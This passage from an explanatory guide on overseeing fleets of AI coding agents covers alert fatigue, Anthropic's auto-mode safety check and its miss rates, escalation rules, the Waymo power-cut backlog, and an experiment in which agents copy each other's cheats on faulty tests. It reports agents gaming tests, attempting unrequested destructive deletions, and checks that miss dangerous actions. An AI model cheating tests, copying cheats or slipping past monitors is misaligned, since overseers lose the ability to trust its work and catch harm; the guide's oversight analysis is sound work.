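|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the fast filter had caught.

Anthropic measured the false alarm rates on its employees' everyday use of Claude Code, but it measured the miss rates on 52 dangerous actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. The 52 cases also leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed, and the check may be worse at catching those.

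In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" a proposed code change might overwrite the change's version history, which the user never mentioned.

Anthropic later gave the model more information about the systems it was protecting. On artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were designed to find the check's weaknesses, so we can't compare the 7% directly with the earlier 17%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

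### Including the person who reads the alerts

The table below applies the March rates to the engineer's 10,000 actions, assuming that a person has to read every alert.

| Per eight-hour day | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 850 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions flagged, out of five | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Total alerts | 854 | 44 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 183 | 1 in 11 |
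| Average time between alerts | 34 seconds | 11 minutes |

The fast filter alone flags one more dangerous action every two days. To find it, the engineer would have to read about 1,560 extra alerts, which would take 26 hours at one minute each.

The engineer doesn't have that much time. At one minute per alert, someone who did nothing else could read 480 alerts in eight hours, so even a perfect reader would catch only 2.6 of the dangerous actions that the fast filter flags.

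With both stages, a reader who makes some mistakes can do better than that. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, typically assumes that a plant operator fails to act correctly one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. A reader with that error rate would catch 3.7 dangerous actions a day among the 44 alerts.

Anthropic's testers did much worse, recognising about 17% of real dangers at first and 5% after 50 prompts. If the engineer recognised dangers at the same rates and still managed to get through every alert, using both stages would stop about 0.7 dangerous actions a day, compared with 0.3 for the fast filter alone. The second stage improves protection in either case, although it makes the check itself miss more dangerous actions.

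Not asking the person at all may be better still. In Claude Code's auto mode, the check blocks a flagged action and gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to do the job. A false alarm therefore leads to one retry. Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In the example, automatic blocking would stop all 4.2 flagged actions without anyone reading an alert. Requiring an engineer to confirm each block could only lower that number, because the engineer might approve something dangerous. The engineer can help instead by allowing a safe action that the agent needs. A blocked action should therefore reach a person mainly when the agent can't make progress without it, or when the attempt suggests a serious problem.

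### How people respond to false alarms

In laboratory experiments, people quickly learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. The evidence from hospitals is less clear.

Researchers at a US children's hospital filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients in 2012 and 2013 for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. Only 13% of the alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care, and 1% on a general ward, required action. The researchers then measured how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms.

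| Alarms in the past two hours that needed no action | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

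Nurses in intensive care responded more slowly to alarms when the same patient had recently set off many unnecessary ones. On the ward, the typical response time did not rise steadily with the number of unnecessary alarms, but the slowest responses took much longer. How busy the nurses were and how ill the patients were may explain some of the difference, and the study was too small to adjust for either.

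A larger study at the same hospital, described earlier for its findings on workload, didn't confirm the result. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), it covered 11,745 alarms, of which 50 needed action. Once other factors were accounted for, the number of recent unnecessary alarms made no difference to response times, but the type of alarm did. Nurses typically responded within 1.2 minutes if the alarm indicated a potentially fatal heart rhythm, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms.

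Staff in Swedish emergency departments also seem to keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms when alarms are frequent. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms, 85% of which signalled technical problems such as a loose sensor. Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms in 11 seconds and milder ones in 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of less than one second for severe alarms and about 21 seconds for milder ones. However, staff can confirm an alarm without treating the patient, and the researchers couldn't tell which alarms were false.

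Doctors and nurse practitioners seem to respond less when their computers show them many reminders, such as those about a vaccine or a blood test. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 of them over three and a half years. Those who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. At that rate, someone who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

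Ancker and colleagues found no effect of the number of patients a clinician saw on whether the clinician accepted reminders, and clinicians did not gradually lose interest in new reminders. This suggests that the number and repetition of alerts matter more than general tiredness. But the study compared different clinicians, and some may have had good reasons to reject more reminders.

The same study found that clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that doctors override more than 90% of allergy warnings in current systems. Many of these decisions are probably correct, but when warnings are nearly always wrong, people have little reason to read the next one.

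### Limits on alarms in control rooms

Chemical plants and power stations have long had too many alarms, and their industries have set targets for how many an operator should receive. The main sources of these targets are the technical standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide usually called EEMUA 191. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines targets from the standard and the previous edition of the guide.

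| For each operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Largest number in any ten minutes | No more than 10 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five per ten minutes. The target of one alarm every ten minutes is based on the time an operator needs to assess a problem, respond, and see whether the response is working.

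Many plants have had far more alarms than recommended. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives a recommended average of 144 alarms a day, compared with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas and 2,000 in power generation.

The Energy Institute also describes a gas plant at Longford, Australia, where explosions in 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms. The plant normally produced 300 to 400 alarms a day, but during one incident there were 8,500, or about 12 a minute, which was too many for anyone to assess each one. The Energy Institute says that even at ten alarms a minute, operators in an emergency soon abandon the alarm list and look for the problem in other ways.

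By these standards, the fast filter alone would put the engineer in a permanent flood of about 18 alerts every ten minutes. Both stages together would produce slightly less than one alert every ten minutes, but the engineer also receives about ten requests an hour, so the total would still be well above the target. At a minute each, the 44 alerts would also take more than half of the ten minutes an hour the engineer has to spare.

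The targets are for large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adapt them. An engineer can judge some alerts in seconds, but others may take half an hour. A company should therefore treat one alert every ten minutes as a starting point and measure how many its own overseers can handle.

### What an alert should contain

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm should have a defined response and allow enough time to carry it out. A message the engineer can't act on belongs in a log. The Energy Institute adds that operators should quickly understand what caused an alarm and how serious it is, and know when the situation has returned to normal.

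For an AI agent, a useful alert would explain:

- what the action would do, as well as the exact command
- what it would affect, and whether anyone could undo it
- what the user asked for, and why the check doubts that this covers the action
- what the engineer can choose, and what will happen if nobody answers.

Anthropic based its check on several incidents, including one in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approval prompt that showed only the delete command would look reasonable. A better alert would also show that the user had not named a job, that this one might belong to a colleague, and that deleting it might be permanent.

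The alert should keep the agent's explanation separate from these facts. Anthropic removes the agent's messages before its check evaluates an action, because they might otherwise lead the check to allow something dangerous. They could mislead a person in the same way. The engineer may still need the explanation, but should see the action and its consequences first.

### Ranking alerts by harm

The most urgent alerts warn of serious, irreversible harm. Anthropic graded harm in past sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, and a company could rank new alerts in a similar way. On Anthropic's scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

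A company should rank alerts by how much harm the action could do, as well as by how likely they are to be real. A 5% chance of leaking the source code is much worse than a 90% chance of overwriting a scratch file. For the most harmful actions, it may be worth sending the fast filter's alerts straight to a person. As calculated above, this takes about 26 hours of reading for each extra danger found. That is far too much to protect a scratch file, but perhaps reasonable for a customer database, especially if only a few actions a day could affect it.

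Some actions are dangerous enough that the check should never approve them. Anthropic's check always blocks attempts to send code or secrets outside the company. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Ranking alerts helps only if few of them get high priority. The process industry guidelines recommend that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. By that standard, about two of the engineer's 44 daily alerts would be high priority. If far more were, either the agents would be doing very dangerous work or the company would be ranking alerts badly.

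### When to group alerts

Alerts with the same cause should usually appear together. The IChemE Safety Centre warns against giving similar priority to alarms for a fault and alarms for its effects, because the operator then has to work out which came first. If twelve agents read the same faulty instruction and all try to delete the same folder, the engineer needs one alert about the instruction, listing the affected agents.

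Repeated alerts are also good to reduce. According to the Energy Institute, nine alarms at one petrochemical plant caused 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which reduced the average alarm rate by 26%. Control room operators can also "shelve" a troublesome alarm, which hides it for a limited time. The limit helps because an engineer who silences an alert permanently may forget about it.

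Grouping alerts is dangerous when one click approves several different actions. Nine requests in a group might be to delete temporary files and the tenth to delete customer records. Anthropic's check sometimes made a similar mistake, treating approval of an earlier action as permission for a new one. The engineer should be able to read related alerts together but decide separately on any action that would do different or more serious harm. A group should also move up the ranking as it grows, since a fault that affects twelve agents is probably more urgent than the same fault in one.

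### Checking work that raised no alert

A lack of alerts may only mean that no check covered the problem. Anthropic's fixed rules allow agents to edit files inside the project folder without any further check, partly because people can review and reverse the changes later. If an agent wrongly changes the claims software so that claims under $500 never need a second signature, the edit won't set off an alert, because the check is meant to catch dangerous actions and this is an ordinary action with a bad result.

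A monitor that looks at whole sessions can catch some problems that a check on single actions can't. OpenAI uses one for its own coding agents, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). After each session ends, an AI model examines the agent's actions and reasoning and sends suspicious cases to people. The monitor has more evidence than Anthropic's check, which deliberately excludes the agent's reasoning, but it runs too late to prevent the action. The two approaches could work well together.

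Neither automated monitors nor human reviewers can prove that nothing has gone wrong. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a monitor to detect models that cheated in its tests, and used examples that people had found by hand to measure how often the monitor missed cheating. AISI still treats the monitor's results as a minimum, because both the monitor and its staff may have missed some cases. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report, examines how monitoring could become less reliable as AI systems improve. A miss rate measured on today's agents may therefore underestimate how often a monitor will miss problems in next year's agents.

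A company can estimate what its monitors miss by checking a random sample of the work that raised no alert. Suppose the agents finish 400 tasks in a month without raising an alert. A colleague examines 50 of them and finds serious faults in two, or 4%, which suggests about 16 faults in all 400. If alerts led the engineer to 20 other faults that month, the estimated miss rate is 16 ÷ (16 + 20), or 44%. With a sample this small, the true number of missed faults could be from 2 to 55, so the miss rate could be between 9% and 73%. Several months of samples would give a more useful estimate.

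The sample has to be random. If the colleague picks work that looks suspicious, the estimated share of faults will probably be too high, and faulty work that looks fine will be missed again. Reviewers also overlook faults, which makes the estimate too low. If they catch only half of the faults that the company plants as a test, the company should roughly double its estimate.

Random samples are much less useful for finding rare, dangerous actions. In the example, the two stages together miss about 0.85 dangerous actions a day among the almost 10,000 they don't flag. Someone who checked 100 of these at random every day would find a dangerous one about every four months. Even if someone found none in 300 checks, up to 1% of the unflagged actions, or 100 a day, could plausibly be dangerous.

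Sampling risky types of action more heavily is more efficient. If 500 of the unflagged actions are deletions, uploads or changes to access rights, and all the missed dangers are among them, checking 100 of them a day would find a missed danger about every six days. The company should still check some of the other actions, in case the danger is somewhere it didn't expect.

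## What should happen when the overseer is busy or many agents fail together?

An agent that gets no answer should move to a safe state by itself, and software should pass its request to another person after a set time. If many agents stop at once, one person should look for a shared cause before anyone works through them individually. Meanwhile, software should pause any agents that nobody has time to watch.

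Some of this advice is better supported than the rest. A power cut in San Francisco showed what happens when hundreds of driverless cars send requests for help within a short time, and experiments have shown that AI agents copy each other's cheating. The case for assigning someone to the agents that aren't in trouble comes mainly from company directors.

### One request and three people

Suppose one of the engineer's agents is moving customer records into a new database table. Halfway through, it finds 300 records with no date of birth, which the new table requires. It asks whether to leave these customers out or change the table, but the engineer is busy with another agent.

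The table shows one way to handle the request. The incident lead is the person who takes charge when a problem involves several agents or people. The time limits are illustrative.

| Who has to answer | Time limit | What that person receives | What the agent does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 15 minutes | The question, the options, and what will happen if nobody answers | Continues with harmless work, such as writing tests that don't touch the database |
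| A backup colleague | 15 more minutes | The same, plus what the agent has done since and whether the engineer has started on the request | Undoes the half-finished move, so that other programs can use the records |
| The incident lead | 30 more minutes | A short summary, the number of other agents waiting, and anything they have in common | Waits |

If nobody has answered after an hour, the agent saves its work, gives up its access to the database and stops.

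The backup should have to accept the request explicitly. Otherwise the engineer and the backup may each assume the other is dealing with it. On company boards, other directors did not reliably make up for an absent director, even in a crisis.

Time limits also depend on how busy the engineer normally is. In the earlier queue example, if waiting agents send no new requests, about a quarter of the requests from 20 agents would wait longer than 15 minutes. With a 15-minute limit, the backup would receive at least two requests an hour, enough to make it a regular job. With 12 agents, only about one request in 15 would wait that long.

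If an agent may be doing damage, however, software should stop it before alerting the engineer, and the time limits should be a few minutes at most.

### Choosing a safe default

An agent can simply wait if it isn't holding anything other people need. It can do harmless work in the meantime, but this gives the engineer more to review, and the engineer's answer may make the work useless. Undoing a change can erase what other people have done since, so an agent should only undo steps that the company has tested undoing. Stopping prevents new mistakes but can leave a job half finished.

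Stopping can itself be dangerous. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, which left some passengers stranded on an expressway. There were minor collisions but no injuries. Some passengers could not get out for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026).

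Aurora's trucks are designed to pull off the road when nobody responds, which is usually safer. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that this assumes a vehicle can get off the road without help. An AI agent may also be unable to reach a safe stopping point without help, so it should begin a risky step only when it already has a way to finish or reverse it alone. In the example, the agent would need to copy the customer records before starting to move them.

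### Three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session

Claude Code's auto mode passes control to the user after it blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session. If no user is present, it ends the run. Anthropic describes the rule as a backstop against agents that repeatedly try to do something the user wouldn't want.

Three blocks in a row suggest that an agent keeps attempting the same forbidden action. The limit of 20 catches an agent that mixes blocked actions with permitted ones. False alarms alone would rarely reach that limit. At the rate measured earlier, each of the engineer's agents would have about two a day, so a single session would have to last ten working days to reach 20.

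The rule counts blocked actions separately for each session, which is a weakness in a large fleet. Suppose a bad instruction leads each of the twelve agents working on the claims software to try a forbidden deletion twice. The check would block 24 actions, but no agent would reach either limit, and the engineer would not be alerted. A company should also count blocks across the whole fleet.

Ending the run is a sensible default at night, when an agent might otherwise keep trying until morning. But the engineer may lose a night's work and find some changes half made. Software should at least save the agent's work and log before it ends the run.

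### Why agents need help at the same time

Agents that run on the same model can all make the same mistake. Those that use the same tools all stop when a password expires or a program changes. An outage at the model's provider would stop every agent at once.

A sudden cluster of requests is therefore a useful warning. The engineer's 20 agents send about ten requests an hour in total. If these requests were unrelated, seven or more would arrive in the same five-minute period only about once every year and a half, so an alarm set at seven would rarely be false. An alarm set at five would react sooner, but it would go off by chance about once a week.

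Agents can also go wrong together by copying each other, and this may not produce any requests at all.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the test. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

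In most experiments, agents worked in teams and could read what their teammates had submitted. The table gives results from several experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the automatic test had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

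Rejecting a cheat helped, but it did not stop other agents from copying it. The AI reviewer let through one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated on the first problem reached 30% after three more rounds in networks where honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where honest agents posted warnings. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

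A warning worked much better if it came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82% copied one that the record showed had been accepted.

These results may not apply to every fleet. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Every OpenAI model Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the networks, cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

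The main danger for the engineer is that this kind of failure is easy to miss. An honest agent reports the faulty test and takes up some of the engineer's time, while a cheating agent appears to have finished, so the engineer's queue may get shorter as cheating spreads.

An engineer who finds one cheat should check every agent that could have read it, including those that have raised no alert. Restarting these agents may also help. When agents continued to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting the cheat from the shared record also seems sensible, but Vaid did not test that.

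### Forty agents at once

Suppose 40 agents stop at the same moment and each needs five minutes of someone's time. One person would have to handle 39 agents before reaching the last, which would wait 195 minutes. Four people sharing the work equally would reduce the longest wait to 45 minutes, because each would handle only nine agents before their last.

| People answering | Average wait | Wait for the last agent |
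|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 minutes | 195 minutes |
| 2 | 48 minutes | 95 minutes |
| 3 | 31 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 4 | 23 minutes | 45 minutes |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the helpers start immediately and know the agents. If the engineer's three helpers need ten minutes per agent instead of five, the last agent waits 75 minutes. If they also take 15 minutes to arrive, the last agent waits 85 minutes.

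Finding a shared cause can save much more time than adding people. If all 40 agents stopped because a password had expired, one new password would restart them all, while answering them separately would take one person 200 minutes. Spending the first 20 minutes looking for a shared cause would save time on average if the chance of finding one whose repair would restart every agent were better than one in ten, and the chance is usually far higher than that when 40 agents stop together.

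The engineer should still try the solution on one or two agents before applying it to the rest, because a wrong solution sent to 40 agents could be worse than the original problem.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. At a dark traffic light, Waymo's driverless cars stop and take turns with other traffic, and sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

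In a later filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and the assistants took longer to answer. The cars were designed to wait for an answer, so some stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

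Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, although not always because of a dark traffic light. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car that loses contact with the remote assistants can continue driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. This fallback apparently didn't cover the power cut, when the assistants were still there but slow to respond. A company that uses AI agents should make sure that a long wait triggers the same safe default as a lost connection.

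San Francisco's emergency dispatchers also had to wait to reach Waymo. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), they called the company's hotline 31 times and spent most of the time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports of trouble with driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so acting earlier would have helped.

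The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo staff explained the company's hesitation at a city hearing, saying they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the power company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

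Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so cars there ask for confirmation less often. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo reported more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

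Since 1 July 2026, California has also required companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The person who answers must know what is happening around the car.

It's not clear how well Waymo would cope with another surge. Before a storm in November 2026, it reduced its fleet and then paused the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). Two cars still got stuck. Waymo seems to have acted earlier this time, but flooded streets are a different problem from a backlog of requests.

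### Dividing the work in an emergency

If everyone responds to 40 stopped agents by answering requests, nobody looks for the shared cause, speaks to the people affected, or watches the agents that are still running.

Suppose the 40 agents are part of a fleet of 60, and four people are available. If one person acts as incident lead and the other three answer requests, the last agent waits 65 minutes instead of 45. If another person watches the 20 agents that are still running, only two are left to answer, and the last agent waits 95 minutes. These delays are substantial, and a company should weigh them against the benefits of assigning people to those roles.

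A separate incident lead is probably worth 20 minutes, because finding the shared cause could clear the whole queue. During the power cut, dispatchers spent up to 53 minutes on one call to the hotline, while the mayor reached Waymo's executives almost immediately. This is some evidence that emergency services needed someone with authority who wasn't also answering routine calls. Waymo says it now has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call, but it gives no figures on how much they help.

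The evidence for watching the other 20 agents is mostly indirect. When one company needed its directors' attention, the other companies they served lost value. The Taobao workers who supervised an AI agent also seemed to favour the customers who depended entirely on them. Neither study shows how often an overseer would miss a fault in a quiet agent during an emergency. If the 20 agents can do little harm, a company might reasonably accept the risk. Otherwise, it could pause them, which would free the fourth person to answer requests. An engineer working alone would have to choose between pausing them and leaving them unwatched.

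Reserve staff should come from outside the fleet, because colleagues who share it will face the same surge. The reserves also shouldn't have agents of their own to watch, or those agents would be neglected instead. This advice, too, is inferred from evidence about directors, though it's clear from the arithmetic that extra people shorten the wait.

Keeping reserves idle would be expensive. Three people on full-time standby would spend about 480 hours a month on duty, but if 40 agents stopped once a month, they would be answering requests for only about two and a half of those hours. It makes more sense to use people whose normal work can wait, such as engineers who are writing code themselves. They would need access to the agents and enough practice to be useful.

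Waymo can already transfer work to another centre and bring in more assistants, according to its letter to Markey. We don't know whether it did so during the power cut, so we can't judge from the incident how well reserves work.

### Pausing agents as the queue grows

Software can reduce the load before anyone arrives to help. For example, it could hold new tasks once six requests are waiting, a backlog of about half an hour. If the queue kept growing, it could pause agents with access to important systems, beginning with those that could do the most damage.

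This rule would sometimes slow the fleet when there was no emergency. In the earlier example, an engineer with 20 agents would have at least six requests waiting about 4% of the time, or 20 minutes a day. With 12 agents, that would happen less than 0.1% of the time. The lost time is therefore small unless the engineer is already overloaded, in which case the company should slow the fleet anyway.

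Pausing 20 coding agents for an hour loses at most 20 hours of agent work. Pausing a taxi service does more harm, because it may leave passengers without a ride. In both cases, the software should wait until each agent reaches a safe stopping point. For example, an agent halfway through moving customer records should finish or undo the move first.

The power cut is the best evidence for pausing early. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests surged, and the streets took some time to clear after that. An automatic limit might have acted sooner, but one incident isn't enough to determine where to set it.

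Restarting agents also needs care. A company could restart them a few at a time, much as Waymo returned its cars to their depots in waves, so that a remaining fault affects three agents instead of 40.

### Practising before it happens

A company can rehearse an emergency by stopping most of its agents without warning on a normal workday. It can then measure how long it takes for someone to take charge, the reserves to arrive, and the last agent to get an answer. A one-hour exercise with four people every three months would take 16 hours of staff time a year, and the company would also lose the work the stopped agents would have done.

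San Francisco has asked California's regulators to require driverless car companies to have emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, and to test those plans with city agencies, both in tabletop discussions and on the road. The request comes from a city that had a bad experience and isn't evidence that rehearsals work.

Small emergencies can provide a similar warning at no extra cost. In June 2025, six months before the power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. If Waymo had treated this as a failed test, it might have improved the hotline before December.

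The company could also use a rehearsal to test the idea taken from directors, by planting some of its test faults in the agents that are still running. If people catch far fewer of these faults than on a normal day, the company should either pause those agents or pay someone to watch them.
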